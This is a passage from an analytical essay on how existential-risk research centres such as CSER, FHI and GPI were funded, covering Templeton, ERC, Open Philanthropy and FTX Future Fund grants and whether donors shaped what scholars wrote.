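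Templeton's grants are harder to explain in this way. The first responded to the complaint that these risks had received "little serious scientific attention", and one of its aims was to enlarge the community that studied them. Building a community was also one of the second grant's three strands. The foundation renewed its support when the project's director changed from Price to Rees, so it was not following one professor. However, both men were founders of CSER, and neither Templeton nor Leverhulme made any of these awards to a junior researcher working alone. Applicants probably needed a professorship to be taken seriously, but Templeton knew it was funding a new subject.

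Price already had a permanent philosophy post outside CSER, and Rees had retired from his own post, so neither depended on CSER for a career. The people they hired relied on fixed-term grants.

### CSER's other income

Tallinn continued to support CSER after the Templeton money arrived. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which collects and assesses applications on behalf of donors, started in 2019 with about $2 million of his money. It recommended three grants to CSER by 2022, worth $235,000, and two more worth $57,000 for a collaboration with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an American charity that supports university research groups. All five drew on his money, either directly or through the fund's starting capital.

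| Source of CSER's income | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn's founding gift | from 2012–13 | not stated |
| Wage and Elenowitz | about one year | not stated |
| Templeton, first grant | 2015–2018 | $2,744,668 |
| Templeton, second grant | 2019–2022 | $1,606,435 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, to CSER | 2019–2021 | $235,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, for work with BERI | 2020–2021 | $57,000 |
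| Isaac Newton Trust and matching donors | 2019–2024 | not stated |

Templeton provided 94 per cent of the known amounts, but its true share was certainly lower. CSER spent £801,000 in 2018–19, and for most of that year neither Templeton grant was running. Unless CSER had saved a great deal from the first grant, most of that money came from other sources.

If CSER spent the first Templeton grant evenly, the grant covered 89 per cent of the centre's costs in 2017–18 at $1.30 to the pound, or 77 per cent at the 2015 rate of $1.50. CSER planned to spend £880,000 in 2020–21. At $1.30 to the pound, the second grant would have covered 47 per cent of that, and the $145,000 that Tallinn gave in 2021 would have covered another 13 per cent. The remaining 40 per cent came from donors whose contributions are unknown.

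Those donors included the Isaac Newton Trust, which supports research at Cambridge and made a five-year grant that other philanthropists matched. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes also thanked the Blavatnik Family Foundation, whose name was on CSER's public lectures, the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment, and an investment company, Ahren Innovation Capital. At least three of the ten named funders count as effective-altruist donors here: BERI, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. On the assumptions above, the effective-altruist share in 2020–21 could have been anywhere from 13 per cent to nearly 53 per cent. It must have been below the top of that range if any of the Isaac Newton Trust's grant went on that year's costs.

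CSER's regular reports do not narrow the range. The public version of a six-month report to its management board has eight sections, on topics such as recruitment, workshops and publications, but none on finance. The missing figures matter most for the years before 2015, when Tallinn's gift may have been nearly all of CSER's money.

By the time the second Templeton grant ended, the centre needed a donor for its most senior job as well. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) reports that the institute's support over the previous year had allowed CSER to fund a new director, Matthew Connelly, for a fixed term of five years from July 2023, and that CSER could not have recruited him without it. The institute recommended another $1 million that month.

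## 2014 to 2026: what research councils have paid for

The four centres' clearest success with a research council came in August 2015, when the ERC awarded Nick Bostrom an Advanced Grant of about €2 million. His project, UnPrEDICT, dealt with decisions about technologies that might cause a catastrophe. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) announced that the grant would allow him and a team to "continue their work on existential risk and crucial considerations". Crucial considerations are ideas that could overturn a person's view of what matters most. UnPrEDICT was about FHI's main subject, unlike ENHANCE, the European project on human enhancement that supported some of the institute's early research.

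The exact award was €2,066,976 for October 2015 to September 2020, according to *Uncertainty and Precaution*, a copy of the EU's project data published by Opendata, web and dolomites. That was about £1.5 million at the time, or £300,000 a year, and the yearly amount equalled 43 per cent of FHI's 2014 budget. The EU paid the project's full stated cost, so on paper Oxford did not have to pay the 20 per cent that a host usually contributes to a British research-council grant. At FHI's 2014 cost of about £55,000 a year per researcher, the money could have employed five people, or fewer if it also covered part of a professor's salary.

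The project's title includes the words "Ethical Decisions" in the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) and in FHI's announcement, but "Environmental Decisions" in *Uncertainty and Precaution* on CORDIS, the EU's research database. None of these sources explains the difference.

### What should replace the precautionary principle?

Under the precautionary principle, people should guard against a serious possible harm before scientists are certain it is real. The CORDIS summary of Bostrom's project gives two reasons why the principle is a poor guide to disasters that are speculative but could be immense.

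Finding out more can itself be dangerous. In some gain-of-function research, scientists make a virus more infectious or more deadly to learn how it might change in nature. Precaution seems to be a reason to do the experiment, because the knowledge might help prevent a pandemic, but also a reason to forbid it, because the altered virus might escape. Experiments in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, raise the same problem.

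Many decisions also depend more on ethics than on facts that scientists have yet to discover. Suppose a disaster would do £1 billion of damage 200 years from now. An economist who discounts future harms by 3 per cent a year would pay no more than £2.7 million today to prevent it. At 0.5 per cent a year, the limit is £369 million. Better climate models can't settle which rate is right, because the answer depends partly on what we owe to people who do not exist yet.

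Bostrom's team divided the research into three work packages. The first, on moral uncertainty, drew on voting theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one choice. A person who is unsure which moral view is correct can treat each view as a voter, with more votes for the views that seem more likely to be true. Suppose a government has to choose between banning a kind of research, allowing it under strict rules and allowing it freely:

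| Moral view | Weight | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Ban | Strict rules | Free research |
| B | 35% | Free research | Strict rules | Ban |
| C | 25% | Strict rules | Free research | Ban |

If the government follows only the most likely view, it will ban the research. In a vote, strict rules beat a ban by 60 to 40 and beat free research by 65 to 35. These weights are invented, and the project's summary does not specify a voting rule, but the example shows how the method can lead to a different choice from following the most likely view.

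The second work package was about ignorance of facts. It included information hazards, which are true findings that could do harm if they spread, and the "anthropic shadow". The shadow arises because a disaster that kills everyone leaves nobody to record it, so people will always find a history without one, even if the danger was high.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall faced this problem in a 2019 paper on the natural rate of human extinction, written for the project. Our species has lasted for around 200,000 years. If natural disasters had a one-in-20,000 chance of wiping it out each year (a figure chosen here for illustration), its chance of surviving that long would have been about one in 22,000. The real risk is therefore probably much lower. However, only survivors can do this calculation, which might make the past look safer than it was.

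The third work package applied the theory to geoengineering, to biotechnology that can be used for both medicine and weapons, and to automation and machine intelligence. The aim was to develop practical rules for regulators and scientists. By the last published report, information hazards had replaced geoengineering as a case study.

### What the grant produced

CORDIS lists fourteen publications from the project, ten of them in journals. The best known is "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), in which Bostrom suggests that science may eventually produce a technology that makes the devastation of civilisation almost certain, unless the world becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance. One of his examples is a world where nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make from common materials. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4* describes the paper as a new framework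 for approaching risks that are plausible but uncertain.

Several of the other publications were about artificial intelligence. Eric Drexler wrote a long report for FHI arguing that advanced AI could develop as a collection of services instead of a single superintelligent agent. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to share any extraordinary profits they later made. Another publication, by Gregory Lewis and colleagues, examined information hazards in biotechnology.

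The team also did research that was much further from regulation. One of the fourteen publications is a paper in formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief. An earlier copy of the list includes a paper by Sandberg and two co-authors on the idea that alien civilisations are dormant, waiting for the universe to cool. So a research-council grant did not have to confine FHI to a narrow set of deliverables the way ENHANCE seems to have done.

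According to its report, the project would also contribute to *The Precipice*, Ord's 2020 book on existential risk, which covers types of risk, the ethics of reducing them and methods for studying them. The report does not claim that the project paid for the book, and Ord had received support from other funders, including Leverhulme.

It is harder to tell whether the team found its replacement for the precautionary principle. The last report covers April 2020 to March 2021, six months past the planned end, but much of it reads as if it was written earlier. It describes a mid-2020 workshop as upcoming and a paper on the balance between attack and defence as "forthcoming", although the journal issue is dated 2019. It also describes plans for a new decision framework and a computer model in which simulated decision-makers follow different rules, some more cautious than others. None of the fourteen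 titles obviously matches either. The ERC paid for influential research, but the public record doesn't show that the project met its main goal.

### The bids that failed

CSER and FHI jointly made the failed European bid that delayed CSER's first hires. According to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, they applied to the ERC in January 2013 for a project called "A New Science of Existential Risk". The grant would have paid for CSER's first research programme, lasting five years, and for joint work with FHI. Bostrom was one of the project's four leaders, so UnPrEDICT was at least his second attempt to win money from the ERC.

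CSER also applied unsuccessfully to the AHRC in autumn 2013. According to CSER, reviewers ranked both proposals highly. The centre said the European bid had always been unlikely to succeed because it asked for a lot of money for work outside the traditional academic disciplines.

If this account is right, hostile reviewers were not the main obstacle, since a bid that reviewers like can still rank too low to be funded. But CSER was writing for supporters, some of whom might donate, so it had a reason to describe the reviews favourably. The reviews are not public, so readers cannot check.

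The public summary of UnPrEDICT, Bostrom's successful bid in the 2014 call, never uses the phrase "existential risk". It starts from the precautionary principle, which lawyers and philosophers had been arguing about for years, and that may well have made the project easier to assess. Bostrom also led this second bid alone, and he may have asked for much less than the four leaders had wanted in 2013. One success and two failures are too few to tell which of these differences explains the result.

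Other applications probably failed without being reported, because applicants seldom publicise rejections. For example, it is unclear whether Sandberg won the small AHRC grant he was hoping for in 2014.

CSER responded to the rejections by approaching foundations. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's first grant to the Cambridge centre, for a programme on extreme risks, began in October 2015, within two years of the failed bids. It was worth about twice as much a year as the research-council grant for UnPrEDICT, an Oxford programme on extreme risks that began the same month.

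### Four grants

Besides UnPrEDICT, keyword searches found three public research grants whose stated subject is existential risk or human extinction. They came from the ERC, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Independent Research Fund Denmark.

| Funder | Holder | Project | Sum | Years | Discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERC | Nick Bostrom, Oxford | UnPrEDICT: decisions about catastrophic threats | €2,066,976 | 2015–2021 | Philosophy |
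| ERC | Jean-Paul Vanderlinden, Versailles | PREFER: how threatened communities judge risk | €2.4 million | 2022–2027 | Environmental social science |
| Independent Research Fund Denmark | Kasper Schiølin, Aarhus | How "existential risk" became a subject of expertise and politics | not stated | from 2025 | Science and technology studies |
| NSF | A researcher at the Oregon Research Institute | Public views of global catastrophic risk and extinction | not stated | 2025–2028 | Risk perception |

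Of the four, only UnPrEDICT supported an existential-risk centre, and only UnPrEDICT was mainly about how to handle the risks themselves. The other three are studies of how people think about those risks.

PREFER sends researchers to communities whose surroundings are collapsing. CORDIS describes plans for work in the Arctic and the Mekong Delta, and the project later added Colombia. The team collects people's stories about the possible end of their way of life, and uses these local threats as stand-ins for a threat to all of humanity. The team is also studying whether the comparison works. A community that loses its fishing grounds can move or ask outsiders for help, but humanity as a whole cannot. Some of the results are only distantly related to extinction, such as a paper on narwhal management in Greenland listed in CORDIS's *Deciphering the lay ethics of terminal risks*.

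The sum for PREFER comes from Vanderlinden's employer, the University of Versailles Saint-Quentin-en-Yvelines (UVSQ, 2022). The university gives the same sum and dates for its other winner that year, which might be a copying error. The sum is still plausible, because 253 winners shared €624 million, an average of €2.5 million each.

The American project will survey the public about risks such as supervolcanoes, nuclear war and AI. *The End of the World*, a summary from the Oregon Research Institute, notes that some people may be indifferent to human extinction or even welcome it. The researchers want to know how these attitudes affect support for protective policies, and they will test different ways of telling people about the risks.

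Schiølin's project treats existential risk as something for sociologists to explain. In Independent Research Fund Denmark's *Imaginaries of ‘Existential Risks’*, he says he will do fieldwork in the United States and Europe on the people who produce knowledge about the end of humanity, and on how bodies such as the UN have taken up the idea. His subjects could include researchers at centres like CSER. He compares the concept of existential risk to eschatology, the branch of theology concerned with the end of the world, and asks who has the right to decide the future.

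Social scientists account for three of the four grants, perhaps because a review panel can judge a survey or an ethnography by the usual standards of its field without deciding whether extinction is at all likely. Schiølin, for example, already had a record in his discipline when he brought existential risk into it. Aarhus University lists him as an assistant professor who leads two other projects, both on AI, one supported by the same Danish fund and the other by Carlsberg. His new grant also pays for a postdoctoral researcher on a two-year contract.

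### What the searches could have missed

The table gives a minimum, because it comes from web searches for "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" rather than from the funders' own databases. Two attempts to find grants in Gateway to Research, UKRI's public record of awards, produced nothing, which is only weak evidence that British councils funded nothing. The searches did not cover Swedish, German, Dutch or Australian funders.

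Searching project summaries for either phrase also misses relevant projects. UnPrEDICT would not appear, and neither would a London fellowship that the EU supported from a 2016 call. The fellowship's description in CORDIS does not mention existential risk, although the topic was close to Bostrom's question. The holder planned to study whether the precautionary principle fits with theories of rational choice, how a group can be cautious without contradicting itself, and when it is wrong to impose risks on other people.

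A broader search, by contrast, picks up irrelevant papers. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, searched a large database of academic literature for the same two phrases and found 3,437 documents. Some used "existential risk" to mean something else, such as an illness that threatens one person. Jehn's team kept 1,105 after removing irrelevant groups of papers and papers that shared too few references with the rest.

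Even so, four grants seem few given how much the field has grown. Jehn and colleagues count about ten documents a year in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023, mostly from the United States and Britain. The comparison is rough, because some of these documents only mention the risks in passing and many papers need no grant. Research councils would be a leading source of money for existential-risk research as a field in its own right only if this count had missed a large number of awards.

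### Catastrophes under other names

Research councils fund research on disasters more readily when the applicants come from an established science. A volcanologist who studies the climate effects of a huge eruption can apply to a panel of earth scientists and never mention human extinction. Jehn and colleagues found no separate cluster of papers on nuclear war, even though scientists have studied it for about as long as human-made climate change. This is probably because researchers on nuclear war, too, have little need for the vocabulary of existential-risk research.

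The NSF funds neighbouring work, such as that of the Center for Innovation in Risk, Catastrophes, and Decisions. NSF's *IUCRC Phase I Duke University* records an award of $1 million to Duke from 2025 to 2030, and NSF's *IUCRC Phase I University of Georgia* records another $500,000 for a partner there. The centre combines the science of natural hazards with insurance and finance, and trains people to work in those industries. FHI did similar work for the insurer Amlin, but for the American centre it is the main purpose.

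Researchers at the University of Manchester won £4.2 million from UKRI under its theme "Building a Secure and Resilient World", according to the Ashton Institute's *Manchester resilience researchers awarded £4.2 million to help build a secure world*. The theme covers risks to individuals, communities and the nation. The award was nearly three times as large as UnPrEDICT's, although most of the harms it addresses would be far smaller than a global catastrophe.

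Public money also went to research on COVID-19. Pandemic PACT's grant record *RAPID* describes an NSF-funded study of how Americans' political loyalties, trust in science and personal experience affected their responses to the pandemic and to global environmental change. Jehn and colleagues found that the number of papers on pandemics rose in 2020, while the number on every other topic in the field fell or stayed level, and suggest that some researchers may have switched subjects.

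None of these grants was for research on how a disaster might end civilisation. A full account of public spending on the hazards that could end it, including asteroids and nuclear winter, would have to start with astronomy, climate science and medicine. The total would certainly be far more than the ERC gave Bostrom, but little of it would have been useful to a philosopher at FHI.

### Government commissions and AI safety

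Governments can also pay for research on these risks without going through a research council. In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. The two agencies gave the work to a research centre that RAND, a large American policy institute, runs for the Department of Homeland Security, and RAND (2024) published the result. Because Congress set the question and officials chose who would answer it, nobody had to find a review panel for an unfamiliar subject. But this approach favours an organisation that already works for the government over a small university centre.

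Public money for AI safety has mostly come through new programmes. In October 2024 the British government opened a scheme for "systemic AI safety", which means protecting society and its infrastructure from failures or misuse of AI. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* gives deepfakes, misinformation and cyber-attacks as examples. EPSRC and Innovate UK, both part of UKRI, led the assessment. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body behind the scheme, received more than 300 applications and chose 20 projects, each with a grant of up to £200,000, so the round cost at most £4 million.

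The larger Alignment Project is closer to the traditional concerns of existential-risk researchers. It funds alignment research, which tries to make AI systems, including systems more powerful than today's, reliably do what people intend. In August 2025 the fund stood at £15 million. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* named backers including public bodies in Britain and Canada, among them UKRI; the technology companies Amazon Web Services and Anthropic; and philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures. It did not name Open Philanthropy. Halcyon Futures is probably the backer closest to the effective-altruist movement, but the effective-altruist share can't be calculated without knowing how much each backer contributed. UKRI was only one of the contributors, so the whole £15 million can't be counted as research-council money.

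FHI had closed before either British programme opened. CSER and CFI were still running, but it is unclear whether they received any of the money. The awards would have been small compared with the centres' main grants. The maximum systemic safety grant, £200,000, would have paid for a quarter of what CSER spent in 2018–19.

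## 2015 to 2022: effective-altruist donors become the main funders

Private funding for research on AI risk grew quickly after January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research to keep AI beneficial. According to Open Philanthropy's account of the first grant round, the institute planned to award about $6 million of this through grants for single projects and larger grants for centres. Open Philanthropy, which Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz set up to give away their fortune, added $1,186,000, according to *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*, by the pair's foundation, Good Ventures.

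Nearly 300 applicants submitted proposals, which went through academic review, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*. Thirty-seven teams won money. The largest award, $1.5 million, was for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre to study the long-term effects of AI and develop policies for it, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015). The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) values the award at £1 million for FHI and CSER together. Sandberg says that FHI's researchers received $1.8 million in the round. This exceeds the whole joint award, so his figure probably includes separate grants to individuals at FHI and may also count Cambridge's share.

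Musk provided roughly five-sixths of the round's money, so under a stricter definition of an effective-altruist donor, only Open Philanthropy's sixth would count. The award was worth about £1.2 million, less than another FHI grant that year, Bostrom's ERC grant of about £1.5 million.

### FHI's income multiplies

Open Philanthropy's first direct grants to FHI were £88,922 in 2016, to hire Piers Millett, a specialist in biological weapons, and £1,620,452 in 2017, for general support. FHI was then taking in and spending about £1 million a year, and most of its money still came from academic grants, according to Open Philanthropy (2017).

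Funding grew in scale in July 2018, when Open Philanthropy made a series of awards to the Future of Humanity Institute worth up to £13,428,434 over three years (*Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*). The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives a slightly lower figure and describes the donation as the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

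FHI's main sources provided about £4.4 million in its first decade. The 2018 awards were worth three times as much, and at full value one year of them would have come to £4.5 million, more than the ten-year total. The £4.4 million leaves out project grants, but even if those added another £1 million, the 2018 awards were still two and a half times as large.

The £13.3 million was a maximum. Open Philanthropy committed £6 million at the start and made the rest depend on successful hiring. By January 2021 it had committed $12,250,810, or about £9.4 million at $1.30 to the pound, a little over twice the first decade's listed income. FHI left a large part of the money unspent because the faculty limited the institute's hiring.

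The donor's own list of grants to FHI has eight entries. Open Philanthropy gives the sums in dollars:

| Purpose | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring Piers Millett | 2016 | $115,652 |
| General support | 2017 | $1,995,425 |
| AI, biosecurity, long-term strategy and training | July 2018 | $12,250,810 |
| New doctoral positions | after July 2018 | $939,263 |
| Research Scholars Programme | after July 2018 | $1,586,224 |
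| Research Scholars Programme, second grant | 2021 | $3,121,861 |
| A survey of economists | not stated | $30,000 |
| Administration | November 2021 | $400,000 |
| Total | | $20,439,235 |

Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI total about £15.7 million at $1.30 to the pound. That is about 85 per cent of the known awards to FHI from 2015 to 2021, including the ERC grant and the Future of Life Institute's money. The Leverhulme Trust's £10 million grant for CFI also paid for a branch at Oxford. If a quarter of that grant went to Oxford and is included, Open Philanthropy's share falls to 75 per cent. These figures are based on awards, and Open Philanthropy's share of FHI's spending was probably lower.

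### Seven grants to GPI

Open Philanthropy also funded GPI from its first year. Its grants list has six entries for the institute, covering seven grants that total $17.6 million. The list would not include gifts from other donors.

| Date | Amount | Term | Paid through |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | £2,410,953 ($3,112,969) | five years | Americans for Oxford |
| April 2020 | $3,298,715 | not stated | University of Oxford |
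| June 2021 | £2,391,333 ($3,333,997) | four years | University of Oxford |
| August 2022 | £2,005,206 ($2,296,001) | two years | not stated |
| February 2023 | £2,065,000 ($2,506,291) | not stated | Effective Ventures Foundation |
| October 2023 | £2,395,000 ($3,078,461) | not stated | Effective Ventures Foundation and University of Oxford |

The first grant was for "three early-career, non-tenured research fellows" in philosophy or economics, according to Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support*. It also paid for two operations staff, a larger office, visiting researchers and seminars. Open Philanthropy describes the 2020 grant as money for additional fellows of the same kind, and mentions no permanent post in either description.

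The same money could have paid for permanent posts, but for far fewer people. If an endowment yields 4 per cent a year and a junior researcher costs £100,000 a year including overheads, a permanent post needs an endowment of £2.5 million. The first grant was almost enough to endow one such post, but GPI used it to pay for five staff and their running costs over five years. All seven grants together, roughly £14 million, would have endowed five posts, or fewer if any were professorships.

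Open Philanthropy does not explain why it chose temporary posts. But it describes the 2021 grant as part of work on "growing the community" of people who study humanity's long-run future, and fellowships bring in more people per pound than endowed chairs do. An endowment would also have committed the donor permanently to a subject that was only a few years old. An endowed professor would keep the post even after losing interest in global priorities, whereas a fellow whose work disappoints leaves when the contract ends.

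Open Philanthropy's later grants to GPI had shorter terms or no stated term. The first grant covered five years, the 2021 grant four, and the August 2022 grant two. GPI received new funding from Open Philanthropy about once every fourteen months on average, and twice in 2023.

The route of the money also changed. Open Philanthropy paid the whole February 2023 grant through the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity that housed several effective-altruist organisations, and described its purpose as "operational costs". In October 2023 Open Philanthropy split its support between Effective Ventures and the university, without publishing the shares. Assuming the 2022 grant did not go through Effective Ventures, between 14 and 32 per cent of the $17.6 million did.

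Neither description includes a reason, but FHI's case suggests one. Its $400,000 for administration went through Effective Ventures in November 2021, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Administrative and Operational Support*, a copy of the donor's record. At the time, the faculty had frozen FHI's fundraising. A charity outside the university can hire support staff and pay bills without a faculty's approval. GPI may have wanted the same freedom, or it may have had an ordinary accounting reason. Either way, anyone using the university's accounts to work out who funded GPI would miss some of its income.

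### Why both sides wanted flexible money

FHI planned to put £1 million of the 2017 grant into its reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, enough for about sixteen months at its spending rate of about £1 million a year. Open Philanthropy said this would let FHI make job offers without first waiting to hear whether a grant application had succeeded, and promise staff that their pay would continue if one grant ended before the next began. FHI had struggled to do either in 2014, when it had £100,000 in hand.

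The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) said that the money would let it hire more flexibly, because it would depend less on "large block academic grants". Sandberg fondly recalls that as FHI later grew, researchers could form their own subgroups, and the institute started a biosafety team, scholarships for doctoral students, and the Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years to explore. He says FHI started the programme because its job applicants were often too focused on narrow topics. A conventional project grant would have suited the programme poorly, since scholars were meant to choose their topics after they arrived.

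General support also suited Open Philanthropy, which didn't have to judge a list of projects in advance. It wanted more thinking about AI risk, and it regarded Bostrom as an unusually original thinker on the subject and FHI as ready to use money at once. It made the grant despite several reservations, which it published. FHI's junior researchers worked without much guidance from a senior figure, and the institute had limited technical expertise in machine learning and biotechnology. Much of its most important work was Bostrom's, and his salary was already funded, so each extra pound might achieve less than the one before.

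Only the 2017 grant clearly fits Sandberg's description of Open Philanthropy's funding as "generous and unrestricted". The largest parts of the 2018 package were for a training programme under Owen Cotton-Barratt, biosecurity research, and work on the governance of AI. FHI wanted to do this work too, so the earmarks may hardly have felt like restrictions. The same was not true of the European grant for human enhancement or of Amlin's money.

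These grants needed approval from far fewer people than a research-council award did. Nick Beckstead, who had been a research fellow at FHI in 2014, investigated FHI's 2017 and 2018 grants and GPI's 2018 and 2021 grants for Open Philanthropy. The Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the size of GPI's 2020 grant, and of the grants for FHI's scholars programme and doctoral positions, by combining its members' judgments. People who knew the field could decide quickly and fund work that fit no established discipline, but applicants they rejected had few other funders to turn to.

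The reserves offered little protection against the loss of the main donor. At its peak FHI had about 40 staff. If each cost £55,000 a year, as a researcher did in 2014, staff would have cost £2.2 million a year, and the reserves of £1.327 million would have lasted about seven months. That was enough to cover a delay between grants, but probably too short to find a new donor of the same size.

### The collapse of FTX

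For most of 2022, the field seemed likely to have a second very large donor. The FTX Future Fund opened in February, funded mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and by June it had put $132 million into 262 grants and investments, according to Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023). Beckstead had moved to the fund's team, which also included William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism.

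Universities were a fairly small part of the fund's giving. Reuters identified at least 20 researchers in the fund's announcements with grants of more than $100,000 each, at universities including Cornell, Princeton, Brown and Cambridge. University-linked projects accounted for more than $13 million, about a tenth of the June total. The fund gave more than twice that to two effective-altruist organisations, with $13.9 million going to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview (Fortune, 2022). Fortune also reports that the fund made substantial donations to groups with close ties to its own board members.

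FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund's whole team resigned. They warned in a letter, which the philosophy site Daily Nous reprinted, that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed. Korbinian Kettnaker had started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October on the promise of $158,000, none of which had arrived. His college gave him until 31 January to find other money, and he left on 1 February.

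Scholars who had already been paid worried instead that they might have to return the money. Under American bankruptcy law, a court can order the return of payments that a company made in the 90 days before it filed. In February 2023 FTX asked recipients to return its payments by the end of the month, though it did not mention the Future Fund by name. One American grantee with more than $150,000 was trying to return it. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Reuters that about a dozen people with grants of $100,000 to $2 million had contacted him, but none of the recipients he had spoken to had received a formal demand. Many of them planned to wait, because FTX had two years from its filing to make a claim. It is unclear how much university researchers eventually repaid.

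Reuters names none of the four Oxford and Cambridge centres among those that lost funding. They may have avoided this partly because the fund lasted only nine months. A centre that had hired ten people on a three-year promise from Bankman-Fried would have been in Kettnaker's position on ten times the scale.

Open Philanthropy stepped in and invited applications from Future Fund grantees who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the longtermist community, including people who had received money but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. It later reported giving $753,162 to help individuals change career plans. That total excludes its separate grants to affected organisations, so comparing it with the $13 million would not show how much of the gap Open Philanthropy filled.

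The rescue left the field more dependent on one donor, Open Philanthropy. According to a second-hand summary on Longterm Wiki, the donor paused its longtermist funding in November 2022 because of FTX's collapse and the falling share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company. Open Philanthropy's money came from a Facebook fortune, which can shrink with the company's share price. The pause must have ended or become partial by February 2023, when GPI got a new grant.

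### Coefficient Giving and universities in 2026

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still pays for academic work. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes a fund whose priorities include academic research and research fellowships. The organisation's larger programmes on catastrophic risk concentrate on AI and biosecurity.

Much of the money is now available through open calls. *Request for Proposals*, a call on AI governance with a January 2026 deadline, was open to academics and typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. In March, CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice from a research centre at the University of Washington, advertised a rolling call for courses, fellowships, conferences and visitor programmes to scholars there. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) was a similar notice to its science faculty about projects on AI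 that could transform society. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertised the largest sum, $10 million to $30 million, for research, policy and other work on the broader question of how advances in AI will affect global health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries.

The donor has also supported students at American universities. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* records a grant of $1.5 million over two years to a programme led by Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, who taught a course called "Preventing Human Extinction". The grant covered student fellowships and some support for faculty. In 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, two grants totalling $380,800 paid for a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory.

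These programmes could bring more people into the field than GPI ever employed, and the open calls let people apply even if the funders don't already know them. But a summer fellowship or a two-year project does even less than GPI's five-year grant to support an academic career. The advertised support is temporary, so a university that wanted to create a permanent post in the subject would still have to find most of the money elsewhere.

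### Do the donors shape what scholars say?

Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp of CSER published the best-known criticism of the field from inside it. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that existential-risk research relies too heavily on what they call the "techno-utopian approach". It has three parts:

- Transhumanism, in their sense, holds that it would be valuable for people to become, or be replaced by, beings with longer and richer lives.
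- Total utilitarianism holds that we should create as much wellbeing as possible, which includes adding more happy people.
- Strong longtermism holds that, in some situations at least, we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

Together these beliefs make the number of possible future lives the main reason to prevent extinction. They also affect what counts as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches "technological maturity", so a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would belong in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think many people would find it unintuitive to treat the two as morally equivalent. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories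 that includes utilitarianism.

They argue that a field that studies risks to everyone should not build one unusual moral view into its definitions, though they do not claim that the approach is false. They propose studying how a catastrophe might happen separately from how good the far future could be, and giving the public more say in the policies that follow.

The paper itself discusses funding only briefly. A note lists the field's large donors, including Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, and the text says that the techno-utopian view "appears to resonate with key funders". It gives the example of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, whose essays on "the most important century" express similar ideas. This shows that a donor and the scholars it pays agree, which could have happened without any pressure.

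More seriously, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. More than twenty people had reviewed drafts, and she said that some of them, often senior scholars, had tried to stop publication because it might offend donors. Some warned privately that critics of the movement's leading figures could lose their chance of funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. She said that she and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified. She also thanked the many effective altruists who had argued with the draft on its merits.

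If her account is accurate, donors can affect what scholars write without doing anything. A researcher on a two-year contract who expects to need the same donor again has a reason to be careful about criticising that donor, even if the donor would welcome the criticism. MacAskill replied publicly that he was sorry to hear about their experience and would be keen to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. The offer may have been sincere, but critics who accepted it would have been funded by the people they were criticising.

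There is better evidence that donors chose scholars who already agreed with them. In making the case for the 2017 grant, Open Philanthropy listed among FHI's strengths that its researchers had "values aligned with effective altruism". Charities with a mission ordinarily want this, but a donor that selects for shared values and supplies most of an institute's money will make those values more common in the field, even if it never comments on a paper.

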